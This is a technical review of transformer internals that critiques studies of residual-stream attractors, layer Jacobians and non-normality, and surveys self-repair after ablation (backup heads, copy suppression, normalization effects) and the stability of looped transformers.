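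This matters for Llama because Fernando and Guitchounts describe its path as curved and "remarkably low-dimensional". With 64 snapshots in 4,096 dimensions, we would expect a smooth curve in a few dimensions even if every sublayer added a random vector. Llama's steps grow with depth, which would change the shape of the curve. This growth also affects how many dimensions each layer seems to need, because PCA on all the layers at once favours those with the largest vectors. So it isn't surprising that a few components describe the late layers better than the early ones.

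A rotation can still be informative if it predicts something else. In *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a rotation in the cortex of resting mice. Its phase when a randomly timed cue arrived predicted whether the mouse would pull a lever. Fernando and Guitchounts report no such connection between a unit's rotation and what Llama writes next. Classifiers that predict a model's errors from its trajectories come closer to this kind of test.

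### Moving the stream elsewhere

The evidence for attractors comes from an experiment that altered the stream as well as recording it. Fernando and Guitchounts laid a grid, typically ten points by ten, over the plane of the first two principal components. They "teleported" the stream to each point by replacing the model's activation with the corresponding 4,096-number vector, then drew arrows showing where it moved over the next 12 sublayers. They did this at layers 0, 7, 15, 23 and 31 (the last layer), using a single prompt, the computer HAL's refusal to obey an astronaut in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

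Fernando and Guitchounts give conflicting accounts of how well the stream recovered. In the results section of the full paper, they report that it recovered best from layers 7, 15 and 23. From layer 0 it often ended up far from its normal path, and from layer 31 it did even worse. Yet in the abstract they place the attractor-like dynamics "in the lower layers". In the conference version, where they call the result preliminary, they write that the stream was pulled back towards its original position at layers 0 and 7, while from later layers it moved systematically but not back to where it had been. Layer 7 is the only layer from which the stream recovers in both versions. The failure at layer 31 is weaker evidence because only one layer remained to correct the change.

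Even a clear return in the plot would be hard to interpret. The replacement vector sets only two coordinates and uses the average over all passages and layers in every other direction, so it erases almost everything the model had computed about the prompt. The stream could return to the right part of the plane without recovering that information.

The stream can also appear to return to its original path without an attractor. Suppose the remaining layers add the same vectors whether or not the stream has been displaced, so a displacement of length 10 stays at length 10. If the stream grows from length 10 to length 100, the displacement falls from 100 percent of the stream's length to 10 percent, and the disturbed and undisturbed runs seem to converge on a plot scaled to fit the whole path. The displacement would have less effect on the output, because the final normalization divides by the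 stream's length, but an attractor would have shrunk the displacement itself.

Attention heads in later layers could also aid recovery by copying information from earlier tokens into the displaced position, if those tokens kept their original vectors. Later components might offset part of the change too, as they sometimes do after an ablation. Either would be a genuine recovery, but it would depend on what those particular components do, not on a general pull towards a path.

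Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from another text. A better test for an attractor would add small disturbances in many directions and track the distance from the undisturbed run in all 4,096 dimensions. The Jacobian predicts the effect of a small enough disturbance.

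### Disturbances that grow before they die

Consider a layer whose Jacobian is

J = [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]]

where each inner bracket is a row. It turns a small change (a, b) into (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, which suggests that every disturbance should halve at each step. The table shows what happens when the same Jacobian applies repeatedly.

| Steps | Size, starting from (1, 0) | Size, starting from (0, 1) |
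|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.63 |

The disturbance (0, 1) grows tenfold in the first step and takes eight steps to fall below its original size. The 10 in the upper-right corner of the matrix adds ten times the second coordinate to the first, while the first has no effect on the second. A standard stack applies each Jacobian only once, so a gain like this may never have time to decay.

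Schur decomposition puts any square matrix into this form by switching to new perpendicular axes. The eigenvalues lie on the diagonal, and the entries above it make the matrix non-normal. The Henrici departure measures how much of the matrix's total size comes from the entries above the diagonal. It is 0 for a normal matrix and 0.998 for J.

### The Jacobians of three models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, again using 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each Jacobian describes how a small change to the last token's vector changes that vector one layer later. OLMo's developers release checkpoints from throughout its training, so the study could include the model with its random initial weights, after 471,000 training steps and after 1.41 million.

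They call these Jacobians exact, but they compute them by running each layer on the last token's vector alone, so the Jacobians are exact for that input and not for the full passage. A lone token always gives itself an attention weight of 1, whatever its query and key. In the full passage, the last token divides its attention among all the tokens, and disturbing it changes that division. The calculation leaves this out, and it also gives the MLP a different input from the one it would receive in context. The causal mask stops a change at the last position from reaching earlier ones, so the calculation doesn't miss any route through other tokens. But it can't describe a disturbance to an earlier token, which attention could carry to every later position.

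For most of the analysis, they averaged each layer's 1,000 Jacobians, but an average may behave unlike any of the matrices in it. If a layer turned a disturbance 90 degrees to the left for half the passages and 90 degrees to the right for the other half, it would always preserve the disturbance's length, but its average Jacobian would be zero. Multiplying averages from different layers can also mislead. Suppose two successive layers both double a disturbance for one half of the passages and both erase it for the other half. Together they multiply it by four for the first half and by zero for the second, which doubles it on average. But each layer's average Jacobian multiplies it by one, so the product of the averages leaves it unchanged.

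Their main measure of non-normality is self-alignment. It takes the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the 64 output directions they turn into, and measures how much the two sets overlap. A symmetric matrix scores 1, and unrelated directions score about 0.016 in a stream of 4,096 numbers. The averages for the first few layers, the middle and the rest were:

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
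|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

In Llama, self-alignment rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, while the Henrici departure fell from 0.91 to 0.47. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a change from mostly rotational layers to nearly symmetric ones.

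"Rotate" is a misleading word for what the early layers do. A pure rotation is a normal matrix that leaves every vector's length unchanged, whereas Llama's first five layers stretch some directions about a million times as much as others. These layers are more like the matrix J, which turns the direction it amplifies most by almost 90 degrees.

The near-symmetry of the late layers comes from the residual connection. A layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix, which that connection contributes, plus the Jacobian of whatever the layer adds. The identity is symmetric, so a layer that adds little looks symmetric whatever it computes. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, Llama's self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth, so the part that the layers compute never becomes symmetric. The size of that part relative to the whole Jacobian falls from 0.96 to 0.52 as depth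 increases. These measurements suggest that the identity causes the trend, although Fernando and Guitchounts say the low self-alignment rules this out. The trend mainly shows that later layers' response to a disturbance is smaller than the disturbance itself, which the residual connection passes on unchanged. This fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that layers in the upper half mostly make small adjustments.

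The untrained OLMo model shows how much of the pattern comes from the architecture. Almost all its layers are near-symmetric because their updates barely respond to a disturbance. Its scores also rise from early to late layers, though much of that rise comes from the very first layer, which scores 0.016. Training lowered the average score in each of the three groups of layers, most of all in the middle, so it produces much of the non-normality.

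They also tested whether each layer's main output directions match the directions that the next layer amplifies most. The overlap was at chance level in Llama and about double that in the trained OLMo. The difference is small, equal to the 1/64 (0.016) that one perfectly shared direction would add with 64 directions in each set.

### Complex eigenvalues

About 98 percent of the eigenvalues were complex in every model and at every layer. A complex eigenvalue means the layer rotates disturbances within some plane as well as stretching or shrinking them. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers "route information through coupled rotational modes at every depth".

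A matrix of random numbers would have almost the same percentage of complex eigenvalues. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub (1994), in *How many eigenvalues of a random matrix are real?*, proved that a large n × n matrix with independent, normally distributed entries has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues on average. For n = 4,096 this is about 51, so 98.8 percent of the eigenvalues are complex. For Gemma's 2,560 dimensions it is about 40, or 98.4 percent complex. Their numerical experiments suggested that the entries don't need to be normally distributed, and *Real eigenvalues of elliptic random matrices* (2021) notes that the result extends to other distributions. The residual connection doesn't affect the comparison, because adding the identity adds 1 to every eigenvalue, which doesn't change the imaginary part.

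If anything, the trained layers have slightly more real eigenvalues (2 percent of 4,096, or about 82) than random matrices do. The percentage of complex eigenvalues also doesn't measure how much each layer turns a disturbance. An eigenvalue of 1 + 0.01i counts as complex but corresponds to a turn of only 0.6 degrees. A layer can therefore be nearly symmetric and still have mostly complex eigenvalues, although a perfectly symmetric matrix has none.

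### How many directions matter from end to end

Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers gives one matrix that predicts how a small change to the last token's vector at the bottom of the stack alters its vector at the top. Its singular values σ_i are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular input directions. Fernando and Guitchounts summarized them with the effective rank,

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

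A matrix that stretches ten directions equally and maps the rest to zero has an effective rank of 10. The effective rank of the complete stack was 6.7 in Llama and 5.9 in Gemma. In OLMo, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after.

They conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end, and that this limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry. The effective rank doesn't support that conclusion, because a low value shows that a few directions dominate the response to a small disturbance, not that the others disappear. If a network amplified one direction 200-fold and passed the other 4,095 through unchanged, its effective rank would be about 3, but no information would be lost.

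The directions that dominate may also differ between inputs. For example, the function that returns the squared length of a vector x responds, at any nonzero x, only to changes along x, so its Jacobian there has rank 1. Because that direction varies with x, the function responds to every direction across all possible inputs. Yet if the inputs are spread evenly around zero, its average Jacobian is zero, which would suggest that it responds to nothing.

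The true difference in effective rank between the trained and untrained models may be larger than the eightfold one Fernando and Guitchounts measured. To keep the calculation manageable, they retained only the 512 strongest directions as they multiplied the 4,096-dimensional matrices, so the untrained model's effective rank could not have exceeded 512. Their description of the drop as two orders of magnitude is true only in comparison with the untrained model's last layer by itself, which had an effective rank of about 4,006.

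The averaging probably doesn't explain why a few directions dominate. Fernando and Guitchounts cite work by Golden, who froze the nonlinear operations in Llama 3.2 3B at the values they took for a given input, making the whole network linear for that input. The stable rank, a measure related to the effective rank, fell to between 1 and 3 over the full stack. The same objection applies to both measures, since one strongly amplified direction is enough to make the stable rank small.

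### Removing the non-normal part

To find out what concentrates the response, Fernando and Guitchounts applied the Schur decomposition to each layer's average Jacobian. They kept the eigenvalues, multiplied the upper part by a factor c, and recomputed the effective rank of the whole stack. The matrix J illustrates the expected effect. Its effective rank is almost exactly 1 because it amplifies one direction much more than the other. Removing the upper part (c = 0) leaves a matrix that halves both directions and has an effective rank of 2.

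| Model | Upper part removed (c = 0) | As trained (c = 1) | Upper part doubled (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The values for c = 1 differ slightly from the earlier ones, probably because the two calculations discard weak directions at different points. In the untrained OLMo model, changing c had hardly any effect.

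Replacing the upper part with random numbers of the same total size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. The arrangement of the non-normality, rather than its amount, therefore concentrates the response, though not in the same way in both models. When Fernando and Guitchounts kept the upper part but placed it in randomly chosen axes at every layer, the effective rank was 16.5 in Llama, still fairly low, but 305 in OLMo.

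They write that removing non-normality "largely dissolves" the bottleneck. This is fair for OLMo, where the effective rank returns close to its untrained value. In Llama, the effective rank rises only to 45 out of 4,096, so the eigenvalues and the axes they act along must already concentrate the response strongly.

The procedure's result also depends on the order in which the Schur decomposition lists the eigenvalues. For example, the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 0]] has eigenvalues 1 and 0. If 1 comes first, removing the upper part leaves a matrix that projects onto the horizontal axis. If 0 comes first, it leaves one that projects onto the line y = x. When eigenvalues are complex, the result generally contains complex numbers, so it can't be the Jacobian of an actual layer. The experiment alters only matrices, not the running model, so it can't show how the model's predictions would change.

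Increasing the upper part from zero to its trained strength made the combined matrix several orders of magnitude larger. This bears on the attractor claim because an attractor shrinks small disturbances, whereas the larger matrix amplifies them. The residual stream also grows, so a disturbance can get longer while becoming smaller relative to the stream. But if most disturbances end up along the same few directions, disturbed streams could look orderly in a plot without ever returning to their original path.

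### Which units the layers amplify

Fernando and Guitchounts also tried to predict which of the stream's coordinates a layer amplifies. They linked each coordinate to the 20 others whose activations correlated with it most strongly, then used a standard algorithm to divide the network into communities. In the trained OLMo model, layers amplified coordinates linked to several communities more than those linked to only one, and the difference was statistically significant in 24 of 32 layers. It was significant in 14 layers at the intermediate checkpoint, in none before training, and in 16 of Llama's 32 layers.

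Gemma mostly showed the reverse, with units that bridged communities amplified less in 13 of its 42 layers and more in only 4. Fernando and Guitchounts connect this to non-normality, since those 13 layers were strongly non-normal and the 4 were nearly symmetric.

These effects are small, with the two groups differing by 0.13 standard deviations in the typical Llama layer. They also depend on how the algorithm draws the communities. With another version of the same algorithm, the effect was significant in one of Llama's 32 layers instead of 16. Fernando and Guitchounts argue that the alternatives give the same qualitative pattern, but that is truer of OLMo than of Llama.

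In all 32 layers of the untrained model, the communities accounted for more of the Jacobians' structure than random groupings of the same sizes did, and by a wider margin than in any trained model. Structure that looks learned may therefore come from the architecture, so Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that studies of this kind include a randomly initialized network whenever possible.

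## Later components that offset earlier ones

Deleting part of a language model often does less damage than expected. For example, removing an attention head that adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token might lower that score by only 0.2, because later parts of the model change their outputs in response and make up the other 0.3. This effect is called self-repair, and it is the closest thing to negative feedback that researchers have found inside a single forward pass.

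The expected drop, 0.5, is the head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the score if nothing else in the model changes. Self-repair is the expected drop minus the measured drop, which is 0.3 in this example.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case came from GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name scored an average of 3.56 higher than the other name. Three "name mover" heads near the top of the model attend to the correct name and copy it to the output.

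Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three heads with averages taken over sentences about unrelated people. The gap between the two names shrank by only 5 percent. Other heads now had large direct effects, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the replacement, four of these had closely resembled the name movers. The others were more varied, and one mainly copied the wrong name. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that rewards redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network.

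Self-repair doesn't require dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. They ran 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's preferred answer. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which had been lowering the preferred answer's score, lowered it less after the ablation.

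In the middle of the model, these two changes together offset about 70 percent of the loss and were roughly proportional to it. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, a straight line based on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the later layers' response.

McGrath and colleagues wrote that the late MLPs have a "negative-feedback/erasure effect", but feedback and erasure are different mechanisms, and deleting a component does not show which one is present.

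### How an offset can look like a repair

Suppose an early component adds c to a token's score, and a later one always responds by adding −0.7c. Together they contribute 0.3c. If we delete the early component, the later one also adds nothing, so the score falls by 0.3c. Because the early component's direct effect was c, it looks as if the model repaired 70 percent of the damage, although nothing detected a fault and the later component followed the same rule throughout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the same numbers to explain what they call anti-erasure.

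A real backup could produce the same measurement. Suppose the later component adds nothing while the early one works normally, and adds 0.7c when the early one's output drops below half its usual level. Deleting the early component then reduces the score from c to 0.7c, which is again a loss of 0.3c. The two mechanisms differ when we weaken the early component by degrees (with c = 1):

| Early component's output | Total with a standing offset | Total with a backup |
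|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

The standing offset also does not stabilise the contribution. Halving the early component's output halves the total, whereas halving the feedback amplifier's gain reduced its output by only about one percent.

McGrath and colleagues wrote simple formulas for erasure and self-repair. In the erasure formula, the later component only needs to read the earlier component's output and reverse it. In the self-repair formula, it must also compute what that output should have been, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish a failure from an output that happens to be low.

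### Copy suppression

GPT-2 Small has a head that works much like the standing offset. Wang and colleagues had noticed two heads that lowered the score of the correct name, which seemed odd in a circuit for finding it. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of them, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7), on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers tend to predict "love" because the word has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

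Much of this behavior is visible in the head's weights. For 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, the head kept 77 percent of its effect on the model's predictions.

In the task with two names, L10H7 lowers the score of "Mary" because the name movers predict it. Without the name movers, L10H7 suppresses "Mary" less. L10H7 and the other negative head, L11H10, accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair in this task.

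The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it. If the name movers are missing, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. In both cases, later heads respond to what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream.

Copy suppression is useful in an undamaged model. Removing L10H7's direct effect was enough to change GPT-2 Small from overconfident to underconfident. This usefulness helps explain self-repair, since a model in normal use never has its heads deleted and would gain nothing from preparing for that. The explanation doesn't obviously extend to the backup heads, though.

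### Normalization as a gain

Rushing and Nanda deleted one head at a time in several families of models to look for self-repair on ordinary text. They found it for many of the later heads, including some in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads, and only the final normalization could have compensated for deleting one.

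Normalization divides the stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the model's prediction often writes in roughly the direction the stream already points, so deleting it makes the stream shorter. S falls to S′, and everything that remains becomes larger by a factor of S/S′. If d is the head's direct effect, the token's score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × score − (S/S′) × d

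Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, d is 0.5, and deleting the head shortens the stream by 2 percent. The first term is +0.31 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.20. This matches the example at the start of the section without requiring any later component to change what it does.

The rescaling raises the other tokens' scores too. If a rival token has a score of 14 and the head doesn't affect it directly, its score rises to 14.29, and the correct token's lead falls from 1 to 0.51. The rescaling therefore reverses about 60 percent of the drop in the correct token's score but almost none of the drop in its lead. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between two names' scores, so a small change of scale can't explain their result.

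Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for around 30 percent, which they treat as a rough indication. They describe this figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in others as a share of the self-repair, so it isn't entirely clear what it is a percentage of.

Normalization is therefore a gain that depends on the size of the stream. If the stream doubles in length, the gain halves and the output stays the same size. A feedback circuit can also hold its output steady, but it does this by measuring that output and adjusting its own input. Normalization measures the incoming vector and divides it by S. This doesn't affect the components that produced the vector, so normalization is feedforward. The normalization steps inside the stack are feedforward for the same reason.

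Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to individual MLP neurons. A neuron is one entry in the MLP's longer intermediate vector, and it adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. In Llama-7B's last MLP, which has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron often made up for at least 10 percent of a deleted head's direct effect. Many of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's score and lowered it less after the deletion, as in the −0.7c example. But different neurons responded on different prompts, and the amount of repair varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

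### Doses instead of deletions

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components respond to an earlier one in the same steady way whether or not anything is damaged. Deleting the earlier component can't show this because it tests only one level of damage, so they weakened its signal in steps.

The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to label simple factual statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. The researchers measured the margin by which the correct verdict outscored the wrong one. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of this margin. They adjusted these "core" neurons.

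If a core neuron's activation is a for one statement and a′ for its partner, Ahmad and colleagues set it to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

A dose of λ = 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. At λ = 0 its activation is halfway between the two values, so it no longer distinguishes the statements. At λ = −1 it has the partner statement's value.

They then measured what later parts of the model contributed at each dose. They worked with "directions", which are mostly single neurons but also include pieces of attention heads. To measure a direction's contribution E, they gave it the activation it would have on the partner statement and recorded how much the margin fell. E is negative if the direction works against the correct verdict. They found that it roughly follows a straight line,

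E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral and γ is the strength of its response to the core. Directions with a negative γ oppose the core's signal, and those with a positive γ reinforce it. The fitted lines for two opposing neurons in Mistral give these contributions:

| Dose λ | Neuron 8773, layer 31 | Neuron 4907, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.79 | 0.00 |
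| 0 | −0.39 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The first neuron works against the verdict in the intact model and stops as the core's signal disappears. The second contributes nothing in the intact model and starts to help when the core weakens, so someone running a deletion study would probably call it a dormant backup. Yet both respond linearly, with a similar kind of slope. Ahmad and colleagues describe such directions as already opposing the core in the intact model. This is literally true of the first neuron, but the second has only the slope before the core weakens.

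Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, with 52 opposing the core and 16 reinforcing it. A nonzero slope shows that a direction responds to the core, but not that the response is linear. To test linearity, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict new measurements at 0.5 and −0.5. The out-of-sample R² was 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Adding a quadratic term predicted the new points considerably better, so the response bends slightly. Past −1, where the core neuron takes values that neither statement would produce, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

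The size of γ is partly predictable from the weights. Directions tend to respond more strongly when the vectors through which they read the stream closely match the vector that the core neuron writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The closeness of the match doesn't show whether a direction opposes or reinforces the core. It also correlates about as well with the direction's contribution in the intact model, so it may not measure γ specifically.

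In the three neurons Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response, and no more than 0.6 percent at doses within the natural range. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30 percent, because the experiments differed in two ways. Ahmad and colleagues swapped one activation for another, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, as deleting an activation tends to. They also measured the margin between answers, which rescaling barely restores.

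They repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 Small, using two of the name movers as the core. Of the ten heads that these could influence, seven followed the law, and all seven opposed the core. Five were among the backup heads. L10H7 had the strongest response, seven times that of the next head. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third, L11H10, had a curved response that became straight when they also controlled L10H7, which suggests that L11H10 had been responding to the core mainly through L10H7.

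These results cover two narrow tasks, and the main one reads the model's answer at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 directions for raising or lowering the scores of words related to truth and falsehood, so the 52-to-16 split may not be typical of a model's components. A fixed γ for each direction on one task doesn't explain why Rushing and Nanda saw different neurons respond on different prompts. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other components might start responding only after damage.

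### Telling an offset from feedback

In a feedback loop like the amplifier's, a change in the early component's output changes its input. After Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, later heads changed, but no connection could carry that change back to the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues also checked 16 directions that the core neurons could not influence, and activations along those directions didn't change, as the architecture guarantees.

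Rushing and Nanda artificially connected a head's output to its input by adding the output to the stream that feeds the head and running the pass again. Some heads then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, while others contributed more. The heads that contributed less would provide negative feedback if their output returned to them, but in an ordinary pass it doesn't.

A threshold is a sign of a different mechanism. Feedback doesn't need one, since the amplifier corrects small losses as readily as large ones. A component that responds only after a certain amount of damage is doing something new, which a standing offset never does. The lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted show no threshold, but each measurement averages 478 to 598 pairs of statements. If each pair had its own threshold and these were spread evenly between 1 and −1, the average would still form a straight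 line. Plotting the response for individual pairs would show whether thresholds exist.

We can also look for offsets in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared what different layers add to the stream across a large collection of text. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs have the same magnitude, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

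Part of this cancellation comes from a general shrinkage of the residual stream and isn't specific to the previous layer's output. According to *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), MLPs shrink every direction in the stream, including whatever the previous layer has just written. The largest part of this effect removes 10 to 47 percent of a direction per layer.

Self-repair can also depend on what was removed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested an image model that combines attention with another type of layer. It compared ordinary ablations with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block had computed, and found that compensation depended on the content of the change rather than its size. This is consistent with later components reading particular information from the stream, but harder to reconcile with an attractor, which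 would pull the stream back after any small displacement.

### Judging a component by deleting it

Researchers often measure a component's importance by how much the model's score falls when they delete it. This gives a reasonable answer when a later component partly offsets an early one even in the intact model. Together the two add 0.3c to the intact model's score, and deleting the early one lowers the score by 0.3c. The early component's direct effect, c, overstates its contribution in this case. If the later component is instead a backup that switches on only after damage, the early component does contribute c to the intact model, and deletion understates its role.

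In the extreme case, a backup fully replaces the component it backs up, so deleting either one alone has no effect and both look useless. Deleting them together destroys the behaviour. GPT-2 Small comes fairly close to this. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating the three name movers reduced the gap between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

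Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's importance in the intact model and again without the name movers, then ranked heads by the increase. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage instead of the name movers, the figure fell to about 40 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

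Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the effect on circuit research. Researchers mapping a circuit mainly need to know which components matter, and the most important ones usually matter so much more than the rest that partial repair won't hide them. Borderline components are more likely to be wrongly included or left out.

The replacement value matters too. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on one statement and −2 on its partner. Setting it to zero is then a dose of −1/3, slightly past neutral. If the activations are 4 and 3, setting it to zero is a dose of −7, far outside the natural range. Using the neuron's average activation is safer but doesn't solve the problem. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for the two name movers in GPT-2 Small and found that replacing a head's output with its average was close to neutral for a typical pair of sentences. But the dose fell outside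 the natural range for 8 percent of pairs with one head and 40 percent with the other.

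## Transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly

Self-repair in standard models involves no feedback, but looped transformers have feedback because they run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. The main questions about looped transformers are whether the state settles and how fast a disturbance dies out.

Most designs have three parts. A few opening layers run once and turn the tokens into vectors e. The repeated block then updates the residual stream x, which often starts as random noise, and a few closing layers convert the final state into a prediction. Many designs feed e into the block at the start of every pass, which researchers call input injection. Looping adds computation without adding parameters. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, has eight layers, but it runs four of them as a block 32 times, for a total of 132 layer executions per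 token.

### Carrying the state and re-injecting the input

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write one pass through the block as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R(x(t), e)

The matrix A determines how much of the previous state carries over, and B determines how the input enters. R is everything else the block adds, including the outputs of its attention and MLP sublayers. If a model adds e to the state, A is the identity matrix. Other models concatenate x and e and multiply the result by a learned matrix. In those models, A is the half of that matrix that acts on x.

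*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured spectral radius of 0.48 for A in a version of Llama 3.2 1B that other researchers had converted to loop. If we ignore R, each pass eventually multiplies a disturbance to the state by about 0.48. After eight passes at that rate, roughly 0.3 percent of the disturbance remains (0.48^8).

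The same shrinkage would erase the prompt if the prompt entered only as the starting state, but re-injecting it at each pass prevents this. Suppose x and e are single numbers, with A = 0.48, B = 1 and no R. With an input of 1, the state goes from 0 to 1, 1.48, 1.71 and so on, approaching 1/(1 − 0.48), or about 1.92. With an input of 2, it approaches twice that value. The value it approaches depends on the input but not on the starting state.

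Like the feedback amplifier, this loop corrects only some errors. An error in x dies out, but an error that the opening layers make in e enters again on every pass and shifts the resting state by 1.92 times its size.

According to *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026), a loop can run indefinitely without getting worse only if its fixed points depend on the input, attract nearby states, and are robust to changes in the weights.

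If the spectral radius of A is above 1, the state can grow on every pass. Prairie and colleagues found that the learned radius was 1 or more in failed training runs and below 1 in successful ones. Their Parcae models keep the radius below 1 by making A diagonal, with every entry of the form exp(−s), where s is positive and learned. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, from 0.0002 to 0.001. Without the constraint, training succeeded only at 0.0002.

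The 770-million-parameter Parcae reached a perplexity of 12.49 on held-out web text, compared with 13.08 for an ordinary transformer of the same size and 11.95 for one with 1.3 billion parameters. But Parcae runs its middle six layers eight times, so it executes 60 layers per token, compared with 18 for the ordinary transformer of its size. When Prairie and colleagues gave looped and unlooped models the same total training computation, looping lowered the loss but consistently improved benchmark scores only in the comparisons that used more computation.

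Looping also makes training more sensitive to each change in the weights. In an ordinary stack of eight layers, each layer gets its own adjustment, which takes effect once. If a single layer runs eight times, its adjustment adds up the training signals from all eight passes and then takes effect in each of them, so in the worst case the effect on the output is proportional to 64 instead of 8. *DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compensates by making the block's additions smaller relative to the carried state. This reduced the loss at every loop count above one in models the size of GPT-2 small and medium.

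### Which models settle

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models for 128 passes on 256 grade-school maths problems. For each layer, they measured how far the residual stream on each pass was from its value on pass 128.

| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Passes in training | Re-injects input | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | No |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
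| Looped Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |

(Except for Ouro, the number of passes is an average, because training varied it.)

In Huginn, the looped Llama and Parcae, the distance fell quickly and stayed small, while Ouro's state kept drifting. The distance must be zero on pass 128 for any model, even one whose state moves at a constant speed, so the evidence for settling is how early the distance becomes small.

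A few tokens never settled, and instead circled or slid steadily in one direction. In Huginn, about 0.02 percent of tokens did this, or 0.14 percent when a long set of instructions preceded the problem. A token counted as settled if its state pointed within about 18 degrees of its final direction on at least 90 percent of passes, a generous test that a token could meet while still circling within that range. Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact percentages depend heavily on thresholds they chose by eye, although non-settling tokens were rare whichever thresholds they used.

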